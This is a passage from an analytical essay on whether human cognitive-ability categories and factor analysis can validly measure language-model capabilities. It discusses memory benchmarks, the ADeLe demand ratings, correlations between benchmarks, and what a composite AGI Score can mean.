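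Many existing tests don't measure any of this. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) points out that tests of long context examine how well a model uses a text in a single pass. A persistent memory also has to record the right information and find it again later. Some newer tests use histories of many sessions, including LongMemEval, with about 115,000 tokens, and BEAM, with up to 10 million, but most of them test the system by asking it questions. *When Does Memory Help?* introduces MERIT, a test in which an agent succeeds only if its actions leave a simulated world in the right state. In the harder tasks, the agent has to act on the latest version of a fact that has changed.

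The systems of 2026 meet part of the restated demand. They carry facts and preferences across sessions at an affordable cost, but they make many mistakes, and their exact recall remains largely untested.

### What the mechanism reading adds

The mechanism reading is most useful for explaining failures and suggesting repairs. Khoja and Hiscott's example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people find the rule behind a grid of shapes. The leading models of 2025 did worse than most people when given the grids as images. Given the same puzzles as text, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Khoja and Hiscott concluded that the models were probably failing to identify the shapes correctly, and that developers should improve the models' vision rather than their reasoning. An evaluator who uses the categories only to sort tasks can observe the same difference, but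 needs some idea of what is going wrong inside the model to recommend a repair.

The mechanism reading also led to a prediction about memory. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights, such as a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the original ones). Khoja and Hiscott called a dedicated memory essential. They thought it would take a breakthrough and might involve lasting changes to the weights.

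ChatGPT's progress supports only the looser version of this prediction. OpenAI built a dedicated memory that improved the results considerably, but that memory is a record stored outside the model's weights. Other developers are trying something closer to the original suggestion. The People's Daily (2026), in *给大模型装上“长效记忆”，这个开源让AI越用越会成长*, reported that a team in Shanghai had released two models with a memory module inside the network. The module can update and retain its contents, and it takes up about 1/66 of the storage needed to keep the full context. On 11 memory tests, the models came first and second among methods that store memories in a model's parameters, a comparison that excludes systems like ChatGPT's. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents another way for language models to retain knowledge as they continue to learn.

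Researchers could also test the mechanism reading directly on a model with a built-in module by switching the module off and repeating the tests. If "long-term memory storage" names a single component, the model should no longer be able to recall stories, apply old corrections or use a cipher it learned last week, while its arithmetic should stay the same. If it forgets stories but still follows the user's preferences, the category covers at least two mechanisms, and the human heading is a misleading description of this machine. Scores alone can't settle this, because a model may fail all the storage tasks for one reason or for several.

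Such experiments are harder for abilities that nobody deliberately built. Engineers who add a memory module know where to find it, but for on-the-spot reasoning they would first have to find out whether there is any one component to switch off. Borsboom's strict account of measurement requires that an ability exist inside a language model and cause its scores. Researchers who study the internal workings of these models have found mechanisms for quite narrow things, such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that a defender of Borsboom's account would have to show a reliable link between internal structures and the whole pattern of behaviour that we call reasoning, and that the evidence so far is fragmentary.

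## Whether a task makes the same demand on a machine as on a person

If we read an ability taxonomy as a classification of tasks, we can ignore what happens inside a model only if a task makes the same demand on every solver. Psychologists had little reason to worry about this with people, who mostly find the same questions hard. Carroll could rank block-counting questions by how many pupils failed each one. But the order of difficulty might be different for a machine, or a question might be hard for it for a reason that affects no pupil.

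The same task can make different demands on different solvers. For someone on foot, twenty steps are harder to climb than two, but for someone in a wheelchair, two are as much of an obstacle as twenty. A demand therefore involves both a feature of the task, such as the number of steps, which anyone can describe without knowing who will attempt it, and the effect of that feature on a particular kind of solver. Counting how many people fail a task measures only the effect on people.

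### A puzzle is new only once

Hendrycks and colleagues define one category in the AGI Score, on-the-spot reasoning, by novel problems that a solver can't handle by relying only on "previously learned habits, schemas, and scripts". Whether a problem fits this definition therefore depends on what the solver has already learned.

Suppose three solvers are asked to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. A girl who has never seen such a problem notices that the numbers form 50 pairs (1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on) that each add up to 101, so the answer is 5,050. Her brother learned last year that the numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and he calculates 100 × 101/2. A language model reproduces the answer because the question appeared many times in its training data. All three are right, but by the definition only the girl did any on-the-spot reasoning.

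Hendrycks and colleagues recommend changing the question, which helps to tell these solvers apart. If it asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 137, a model that has memorised only "5,050" will fail, while the brother's formula still gives the answer, 9,453, without any new thinking. If it asks for the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99, the brother has to adapt his formula, while the girl can use the pairs she has just discovered (25 pairs of 100, or 2,500). Each version is a reasoning problem for some of these solvers and a routine exercise for others.

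Previous exposure to test questions is also a problem when researchers test people. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) compares language models with 473 adults on several tests, including a set of short puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. Many of the adults had seen some of the puzzles before, so the researchers used the number each person had seen to estimate what that person would have scored without having seen any. They could do this because people can report, more or less reliably, which puzzles they recognise. To find out which puzzles a language model has seen, researchers would need to search its training data, which companies seldom publish.

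A defender of the task reading could define a novel problem as one that a typical well-educated adult has not learned to solve. This keeps each puzzle in one category, but it lets a machine earn points for reasoning by remembering answers. Defining novelty separately for each solver avoids that, but it makes the category partly about the solver. In practice, evaluators can write new puzzles and keep them secret so that no solver has seen the exact question, though a model may have trained on thousands of similar ones. A puzzle would stop being a test of reasoning soon after someone published it, even though the puzzle itself had not changed.

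The difficulty is less serious for most of the other categories, because abilities such as arithmetic and pitch discrimination aren't defined by whether the problem is new. But on-the-spot reasoning matters a great deal to claims about generality, because a general system should be able to handle problems that are new to it.

### Easy for people, hard for machines

A machine that can prove theorems but can't read a clock isn't necessarily a problem for treating a human ability taxonomy as a classification of tasks. The two tasks belong to different categories, and the machine may have more of one ability than of the other. It would be a bigger problem if two tasks in the same category differed in difficulty in opposite directions. If one visual task were harder than another for people but easier for machines, people and machines could not share a scale of difficulty for visual tasks.

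*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is the best-known recent collection of tasks that are easy for people. Most people can answer each of its 544 questions without special knowledge. In one, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. In another, it has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

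The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model succeeded consistently, across repeated tries and all four variants. On the consistency measure, the top five averaged 85.8%, although they reached 100% when an occasional success was enough. For one of the 18 models, these two measures differed by 80 percentage points.

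Four variants of a counting question make nearly the same demand on a person. If a model can solve one variant but not the next, the difference between them must affect the model more than it affects people. Some of the inconsistency is chance, though, because a model can give different answers to exactly the same question.

How Kelly and colleagues chose the questions also limits what the results show. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and the reviewers kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. If a model correctly answers 999 out of every 1,000 easy questions, someone who tries a million of them will still collect about 1,000 failures, enough to fill this exam almost twice. Researchers can use the exam to prove that such failures exist and to compare models, but not to estimate how often the failures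 happen in ordinary use.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than with text. The choice of questions may have affected this share too, but other studies also find that models often fail because they misread the picture. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive visual puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. Some required the solver to rotate, fold or cut an object mentally. Perception errors caused 35 of the 63 failures on these, and across all the puzzles the most common error was misjudging depth. A psychologist would list such puzzles under spatial reasoning, because people with normal sight hardly notice the effort of seeing the object, but for these models the puzzles tested vision at least as much.

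*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 tasks that depend on visual intuition by cause. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to missing something the picture only implied, and 5% to abstract reasoning. On a task that at least five models failed, typically about 80% of the failures had the same cause. The tasks therefore seem to be hard for current models in a consistent way, much as Carroll's piles of blocks were for pupils.

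A defender can argue that seeing the picture was always one of the demands, and that nobody noticed it because nearly everyone could do it. An experiment can also separate this demand from the others. *Lost in Perception* (2026) reports that when models received accurate descriptions of the diagrams, they solved many physics and geometry problems they had previously failed. They still failed some, presumably because the reasoning was also too hard. The experiment covered only five models and left out the strongest commercial ones, but the method is sound. Like Carroll, the researchers looked for the attribute that made a problem hard, and they went further than he did by changing it.

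This reply works less well when a demand comes from how the solver receives the problem. To count the letters in a word, for example, an adult can look at the word and count, but a language model that receives the word as a single token must have learned its spelling. If someone puts a space between the letters, each letter usually becomes a separate token, and the model no longer needs to have learned the spelling. A person would hardly notice the difference. To include this demand in a list, an evaluator has to know something about how the machine takes in text.

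### When different scores reflect the same difficulty

Percentages can make people and machines look more different than they are. *FlowBench* (2026) compares them on questions about scenes with a moving object. Some questions concern relations, such as which object is closer to another, and others involve a threshold, such as how many objects lie within a certain distance. The last column divides the odds of a correct answer on the relational questions by the odds on the threshold questions.

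| | Relational questions | Threshold questions | Drop in points | Odds shrink by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.2% | 71.3% | 15.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.2% | 85.6% | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (low effort) | 89.5% | 80.6% | 8.9 | 2.1 |

*FlowBench* concludes that people and models have different strengths, because the models' lead is largest on the threshold questions. But those questions may have been harder by the same amount for people and GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-6 Astra better at both kinds of question. Under Carroll's formula, if nobody can guess the answer and the slope is the same, making a task harder by a fixed amount divides every solver's odds of success by the same factor. On the threshold questions, people's odds fell from about 6.8:1 to 2.5:1 and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 16.2:1 to 5.9:1, both by a factor of 2.7.

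This is only suggestive, because people and models answered different subsets of the questions, some answers may have been easy to guess, and Claude's odds fell by less. Even where the odds fell by the same factor, the difficulty could still have different sources. People often answered as if nothing had moved. They got 84% right when the movement made no difference to the answer and only 68.5% when it did. Still, a difference in percentage points is not enough to show that machines face different demands.

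### Rating the demands of 16,108 questions

The strongest support for the task reading comes from ADeLe, which rates the demands of each question instead of relying on how many people fail it. Zhou and colleagues first described the method in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. They wrote a rubric for each of 18 demands, which describes levels from 0 to 5 or more and gives three sample questions per level. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 demands. For example, a puzzle that asks what follows from four premises, including "all A are B" and "some B are C", might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds.

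The rubrics for these scales still reflect a view of what people find hard, even though a rater needs to know nothing about the machine that will attempt a question. As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues expected about one person in 10 to answer a level 2 question correctly, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They based this rule partly on statistics on how many people reach each stage of education, and did not check it by giving the questions to thousands of people.

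To check the ratings, five members of the team rated a sample of the questions and discussed their larger disagreements. Agreement between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged .86 on an index where values above .7 usually count as good. People and GPT-4o therefore apply the rubrics in much the same way, but this doesn't show that a higher rating makes a question harder for a machine. To test that, Zhou and colleagues gave the questions to 15 language models.

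They summarised each model's results as an ability profile, with one number for each demand. To find a model's ability in natural science, for example, they grouped the questions by their level on that demand, leaving out any with a higher level on another demand. They then calculated the share of correct answers at each level and fitted a falling curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

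Meta's Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions that qualified for its natural science curve, and its ability was 4.3. If an evaluator added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change. The ability also doesn't depend on how other models perform, since it is calculated from one model's answers alone.

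This curve is Carroll's person characteristic function applied to machines, and Zhou and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of that function. ADeLe's logical reasoning scale is also a rough substitute for the measure of rule complexity that Carroll lacked, though it relies on a rater's judgement rather than a physical unit.

The two methods also treat guessing differently. Carroll put the threshold halfway between the guessing rate and certainty, which is 62.5% for a question with four options. ADeLe always uses 50% and records separately how easy each question is to guess. A model that knows the answers to a third of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest will get half the set right, so its ability will look higher under ADeLe than under Carroll's method.

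Ability scores above 5 deserve particular caution. The battery has few questions at level 5 and none rated higher, so Zhou and colleagues assumed that success falls to zero at level 20, and gave that assumption as much weight as all the observed results together. The ability score of a model that still does well at level 5 therefore depends partly on this assumption.

The profiles can explain results that seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues cite a DeepSeek model that scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both sets supposedly test mathematical reasoning, so people could use the scores to support opposite views of the model. The model's reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5, well above the level 2 or less that a typical GSM8K question demands, but the OlymMATH questions are mostly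 around level 4 and sometimes reach 5.

### Predicting results on new tasks

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard for machines, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models. It estimated the model's chance of success on a question using only the question's 18 ratings and a figure for how easy the answer was to guess, not the question itself.

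They compared this method with two others that used the question's wording. One was a small Llama model that they trained further to predict success from the text. The other used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings.

A predictor's score is the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a random question the model answered correctly than to a random question the model answered incorrectly. Random guessing scores .5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, with more weight given to the stronger ones.

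| Information the predictor used | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 ratings and guessability | .84 | .81 | .75 |
| The question's text (further-trained Llama) | .84 | .79 | .69 |
| The question's text (word embeddings) | .81 | .74 | .48 |
| Only atypicality, volume and guessability | .74 | .70 | .64 |
| Everything except those three | .83 | .80 | .73 |

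On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the further-trained Llama model. They did better when the researchers tested on whole benchmarks left out of training, which often differ in style and subject from the training benchmarks. The predictor based on word embeddings did slightly worse than chance on these, presumably because it had learned associations that held only in the earlier benchmarks. The ratings also gave more accurate probabilities. On new benchmarks, these were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama method.

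As the last two rows show, atypicality, volume and guessability account for much of the predictive success by themselves, but leaving them out reduces it very little, because atypicality and volume tend to be high when the other ratings are high. The scores therefore can't show how much of the prediction depends on demands such as reasoning and how much on questions being long, unusual or hard to guess.

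Prediction also got worse for models that reason at length before answering. The prediction score for OpenAI's o1 fell from .85 on familiar tasks to .71 on new benchmarks, while the score for GPT-4o fell only from .88 to .83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the better models. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than o1, so testing the method on them would require adding many harder questions to the battery.

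### One set of ratings for every solver

The ratings for a question were the same whichever model attempted it. If demands depended entirely on the solver, the ratings could not have predicted success. ADeLe therefore supports an important part of the task reading, because a description of a question written without knowledge of the solver can indicate how hard the question will be for a range of language models.

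But the predictors could learn that the same demand affects each model differently. In the stairs example, a predictor trained on people who walk would learn that success falls gradually as the number of steps rises. One trained on wheelchair users would learn that even one step means failure. Both would predict well from the number of steps, even though stairs affect the two groups differently.

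The predictors relied on different demands. Logical reasoning was the second most important demand for the Llama models and the fifth for OpenAI's, but it was not among the top ten for the DeepSeek models. This doesn't prove that logical problems affect DeepSeek's models differently, because a demand also becomes less useful for prediction when a model can meet it on almost every question.

A simpler test in the *Nature* supplement treats every demand and every model alike. Zhou and colleagues subtracted each demand from the model's ability on the same scale, converted the differences into probabilities with one fixed formula, and averaged them. This rule scored .76. The same procedure scored .70 with Bloom's taxonomy, a list of learning goals used in education, and .67 with a list of common uses of AI. The result suggests that a given gap between ability and demand means something similar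 for different language models. However, the abilities came from the same questions, so this was not a test on new tasks.

Zhou and colleagues examined each demand using only the questions where no other demand had a higher level. Success tended to fall as the demand's rating rose, except for spatial and physical reasoning. This may be because the battery contains few difficult spatial questions. The features that raters regarded as spatially demanding may also not have been what made these questions hard for the models.

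The larger gap in the evidence is that no people took the test. All 15 solvers were language models trained on large amounts of text, so predicting their results successfully can't show that a demand affects a machine in the same way as a person. ADeLe also covers only text, whereas much of the evidence that different things are hard for machines and people involves pictures. A direct test would give the same rated questions, including visual ones, to people and machines, and compare how quickly their odds of success fall as each demand rises. If the order of difficulty within a category often reversed between people and machines, the task reading would be doubtful.

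Even that test would not remove the problem with on-the-spot reasoning. ADeLe's atypicality scale comes closest to addressing it, since it rates how unlikely a question is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in tests. This is a reasonable estimate of how new a question will be to a model trained on public text. But if a developer later trains a model on a question that GPT-4o rated as highly unusual, the model can answer from memory, and the rating will not change.

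## Whether success on one task in a category predicts success on the others

A psychologist can give a child three reasoning tests and then describe the child's reasoning in general, because people who do well on some reasoning tests tend to do well on the rest. Anyone who fills in an AGI Score makes a similar inference. GPT-5's 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning came from a handful of tests, but the category covers every problem that a solver has to work out afresh. The correlations that justify the psychologist's inference were found in people. They may not hold for models, because a developer can train a model heavily on one kind of puzzle and hardly at all on a similar one. Evaluators therefore need separate evidence that a model that does well on some tests in a category will tend to do well on the others.

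Suppose that four machines attempt two tasks in each of two categories (the scores are invented).

| | Category A, task 1 | Category A, task 2 | Category B, task 1 | Category B, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| Machine 2 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Machine 3 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| Machine 4 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 50 |

In both categories the average is 50 on the first task and 60 on the second, and the scores are equally spread out. But the two tasks correlate at .8 in category A and at 0 in category B. If a fifth machine scores 70 on the first task in category A, the best straight-line prediction for the second is 60 + .8 × (70 − 50), or 76. In category B the best straight-line prediction is the second task's average, 60, so the evaluator could have made it without testing the machine.

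High correlations within a category aren't quite enough to justify the category. If a mathematics test correlates at .8 with another mathematics test and also at .8 with a geography quiz, an evaluator can use the first test to predict either one equally well, and the heading "mathematics" adds nothing. Psychologists therefore check that tests of one ability correlate with each other (convergent validity) and that they correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

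### The first factor analyses of language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made the earliest attempt, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. By Kearns's account, they analysed the scores of 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The reasoning factor covered both mathematics and induction, much as Carroll's fluid intelligence does. The three factors reproduced the correlations between tasks poorly, with a fit of .70, where psychologists usually want at least .90. Comprehension scores correlated at .70 with the logarithm of model size.

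Ilić and Gignac (2024) tested the human categories more directly. They took 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They assigned the tests in advance to CHC abilities, including fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. Kearns reports that they could not get an acceptable fit when they treated these abilities as separate factors. The version that fit had a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, and a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge. The average correlation between tests was .73. Success on one test in a category therefore predicted success on the others, but apparently not much better than it predicted success on tests in other categories.

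### Model size as the common factor

Kearns suspected that a general factor of this kind mostly reflects model size. The thesis uses 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems that earlier language models did poorly on, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. Across 4,395 models, the average correlation between tasks was .64. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and model size predicted 47% of the variation in that factor.

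Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", which includes size explicitly:

ability = w × log(*n*) + u

adjusted score = λ₁ × ability₁ + … + λ₅ × ability₅ + e

Here *n* is the number of parameters, *w* is the effect of size on that ability, and *u* is the part of the ability that size doesn't explain. Each task's score depends on five such abilities, weighted by the task's loadings, and on an error term. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in ability, and no factor has to represent size.

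The scores need adjusting because they can't rise above 100% and seldom fall far below the guessing rate, so a larger model gains less near either end. On a test with two options per question, the adjustment counts a rise from 90% to 97% the same as a rise from 75% to 90%.

No factor dominated in the structured model. The three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, and Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by leaving out size. But the thesis contains evidence against this explanation. Kearns also fitted a version with adjusted scores but no term for size, and the shares were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%), so the adjustment alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. All three factors in the structured model also still rise with size. The structured model predicted tasks left out of the analysis better than a rival method did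 for 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement could easily be due to chance.

A simpler calculation in the thesis gives better evidence about the role of model size. Kearns subtracted the score predicted by a model's size from each actual score and correlated the remainders. The average correlation fell from .64 to .48, so size seems to explain part of the correlation between scores, but much of it remains.

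An evaluator who only wants to predict results may not care why two tasks correlate. If larger models do better on both, a large model that passes one will probably pass the other. But correlations that come from size are less useful for comparing the leading models, which are probably all very large. Kearns's data also includes none of those models, because the leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025 and covered only models that anyone could download.

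### Whether the headings add anything

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation between models' scores on two benchmarks was .79 when both were in the same category and .68 when they were in different ones. Scores therefore predict each other somewhat better within a category, but a model's coding scores still predict its mathematics scores fairly well. Epoch AI warns that some pairs of benchmarks had few models in common, and that a wide range of release dates inflates the correlations. The range has this effect because a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any benchmark.

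Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) test labels more strictly in *AI Cartography*. They analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, again using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. They then shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random and repeated the analysis. If the labels had captured what the questions had in common, the structures should have fitted badly after shuffling, but the more flexible ones still fitted well. Hardy and colleagues conclude that benchmark labels explain only part of the correlation between questions that remains once the general factor is removed. A carefully chosen ability category might explain more, since these labels are only benchmark names and one of the benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard, mixes many kinds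 of task.

Mathematics may not be a single category for language models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer took 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, removed the general component, and correlated the remainders. School word problems correlated with writing code (.53), while competition mathematics correlated with advanced science questions (.59). In a related analysis, school and competition mathematics were negatively correlated.

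Some negative correlations are unavoidable with this method. All five benchmarks count almost equally towards the general component, so what is left of each model's scores once that component is removed must sum to about zero. This alone forces an average correlation of about −.25, and Krakauer's average was −.24. The positively correlated pairs are therefore more informative, but their correlations were not stable. Competition mathematics and advanced science correlated at .92 among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and at .13 among seven from the following six months. With so few models, either figure could be due to chance.

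*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives more support to the categories in human taxonomies. Its analysis produced four abilities, with school and competition mathematics under the same one. Three tests of common sense were also grouped together.

Direct comparisons of two tests meant to measure the same human ability are rare. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports three. The last column of the table adds a 95% interval, calculated from the correlation and the number of models.

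| Ability | The two tests | Models | Correlation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Picture matrices; ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 6 | .87 | .20 to .99 |
| Working memory | Searching boxes for tokens; questions about a long text | 10 | .43 | −.27 to .83 |
| Flexibility | Sorting cards by a changing rule; switching between tasks | 10 | .24 | −.46 to .76 |

The first result gives some support to the fluid reasoning category, especially since the matrix scores hardly correlated with the models' general average (.09), but six models are too few to establish much. With so few models, the other two correlations could be zero or as high as those between good human tests. The researchers attribute the weaker correlations to differences in how much the two tests demand. That is plausible, but it would also mean that neither test can substitute for the other.

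### Whether the correlations extend to new tasks

A category includes tasks that nobody has tried yet, and high correlations among familiar benchmarks may not extend to them. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham describes two explanations for the correlations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores, but only the deep one would produce models that also do well on tasks their developers had never thought about.

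Burnham looked for evidence using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation. This sum, the first component, accounted for about half of the variation. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise, but models that scored high on it were good at using computers to carry out tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Burnham takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on computer use and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. Burnham filled in many missing scores using similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they were.

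Success may also carry over in only one direction. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, studied more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks, accounting for the base models that many of them shared. They found a causal chain from general problem-solving to instruction-following to mathematics. If they are right, training that improves general problem-solving should also improve mathematics, but training in mathematics need not improve general problem-solving. A correlation between the two abilities would not show which one affects the other.

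The ADeLe Team, the group behind Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings, thinks that factor analysis is the wrong tool for these questions because its results depend on which models and tests go into it. The studies do disagree:

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 34 tasks | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 1 general, 1 narrower |
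| Jin and colleagues | Over 1,500 | 6 benchmarks | 3 in a chain |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks | 5 |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks | 1 general, 6 narrower |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 1 |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 1 |

The methods also differ, so differences in models and tests can't explain all of the disagreement. Hardy and colleagues, for example, specified their six narrower factors in advance. But the ADeLe Team is right that models change quickly enough to affect the results. An ability that most models lack one year may produce a factor the next, once some developers have learned to train it.

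The ADeLe Team adds that it is inconsistent to credit language models with only one to three abilities while calling their abilities jagged. This argument is weaker, because a single factor can rank models on two tasks even when their profiles are jagged, as when every model is far better at algebra than at reading clocks.

### A checklist without factors

A defender of the checklist can reply that it never needed factors. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its average performance over a distribution of tasks:

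generality of M = average of f(M, t) over tasks *t* drawn from Q

f(M, t) is the model's score on a task, from 0 to 1, and Q sets the chance of drawing each task. Dhar and colleagues compare three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One tries to do well across all three sports, one prepares only for handball and badminton, and one looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind them all. The first engineer doesn't have to assume that the sports have anything in common. In the same way, an entry for visual processing could estimate the share of visual tasks that a machine can do, whether or not success on one goes with success on another.

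This reply is sound, but it makes the checklist much more expensive to fill in. Suppose that an evaluator wants to compare machines on a category containing a very large number of tasks, and that the tasks correlate at *r* on average. If the evaluator tries *n* of them, the machines' averages on the sample account for this share of the variation in their averages over the whole category:

share = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

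The table shows how many tasks the evaluator needs for the share to reach seven-eighths.

| Average correlation between tasks | .7 | .5 | .3 | .1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks needed | 3 | 7 | 17 | 63 |

Three tests are enough to score a category if its tasks correlate with each other as strongly as good tests of a single human ability do. If the tasks correlate at .1, it takes 63 tests.

An evaluator with only one machine, and no correlations to rely on, can still draw tasks at random from the category. A machine that passes three in a row might still be able to do only 37% of the category's tasks, because a machine with that success rate would pass all three about 5% of the time. To rule out a machine that can do only 95% of the tasks, using the same 5% threshold, the evaluator would need 59 passes in a row.

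These calculations assume a defined pool of tasks. The AGI Score doesn't define one, and evaluators who choose their own tasks are likely to pick ones that already exist as tests. Using many questions from one dataset doesn't solve the problem. Hardy and colleagues found pairs of questions that remained linked after they allowed for every factor, so a thousand questions of the same type may provide little more evidence than a few different tasks.

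Failures need the same caution, since a machine that fails three tasks in a category might pass most of the others if the tasks are unrelated. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage was more informative, because a model that keeps nothing between sessions is bound to fail every such task. Someone who knows how a machine works can sometimes generalise from very few results, which a defender of the pure task reading can't do.

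Demand ratings are another way to generalise from one task to others. Zhou and colleagues used them to predict results on unfamiliar benchmarks, so success on one question can be evidence about others with similar ratings, even if no factor connects them. A task's ratings would then matter more than its category for predicting success.

### A study for each category

Freiesleben describes how researchers could test whether the human categories apply to language models. They would first check whether different teams' benchmarks for a narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence, gave similar results. Next they would combine scores on narrow tasks into a reasoning score and compare it with scores for other abilities. If CHC theory applies, reasoning should correlate with working memory and be largely independent of emotional intelligence. If the results didn't match, Freiesleben would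 usually suspect the benchmarks first, since AI researchers have less experience than psychologists in designing valid tests.

Researchers could test whether a few tasks can represent a category by using them to predict scores on the others. For visual processing, they would leave out one visual task, predict the models' scores on it from three other visual tasks and then separately from three tasks in other categories, and repeat this for every visual task. If the visual tasks predict clearly better, the category is useful and a small sample of its tasks may be enough. If both sets predict equally well, researchers can generalise from a few tasks but don't need the category to do so. If both predict poorly, researchers need a much larger sample of the category's tasks or should divide the category.

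The main obstacle is finding enough independent models. If researchers find a correlation of .5 among 10 models, the true value could be from about −.2 to .86. With 100 models, the range narrows to between .34 and .63. Variants of one base model don't count as separate cases, and the researchers would also have to account for model size and release date. They would need private tasks, including some that no developer is likely to have trained for, because results on the familiar benchmarks can't distinguish Burnham's two worlds.

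A training experiment would require fewer models. Researchers could train a model on one task in a category and see whether its scores rose more on the other tasks in that category than on tasks outside it. They would have to repeat the experiment when developers changed how they build models.

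## What a total score built from the categories can mean

GPT-5's results in the ten categories of the AGI Score add up to 57%. Even if evaluators had tested it on enough private tasks to remove all doubt about each result, they would still have to explain what the total measures. They would know that GPT-5 was excellent at mathematics and kept nothing from one session to the next, but the total could mean two different things. It could estimate a single quality that affects all ten results, or it could be a summary whose makers chose what to include and how much each part should count.

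### Measuring a cause or compiling an index

Ten thermometers in a room give similar readings because the air temperature causes them all, and averaging the readings gives a better estimate of that temperature. Psychologists call such a score reflective. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, by contrast, is a formative score. It only combines the share prices of 30 large American companies, and it rises because those prices rise. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) uses the Dow Jones to explain what an IQ might be, and *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* similarly contrasts temperature with an economic index.

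The two kinds of score correspond to different equations:

reflective: score*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* × F + e*ᵢ*

formative: total = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₁₀ × score₁₀

The reflective equation is the one from factor analysis, with F as the common cause, and the correlations between scores can refute it. The formative equation defines the total as a weighted sum of the components, with a weight, w, for each. No data could refute this equation, because any ten numbers have a weighted sum.

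Removing one of the ten thermometers makes the average a slightly less precise estimate of the same temperature, but removing long-term memory storage from the AGI Score would change what the total measures. GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 63%, and the total would no longer depend on whether a system can learn something on Monday and use it on Wednesday.

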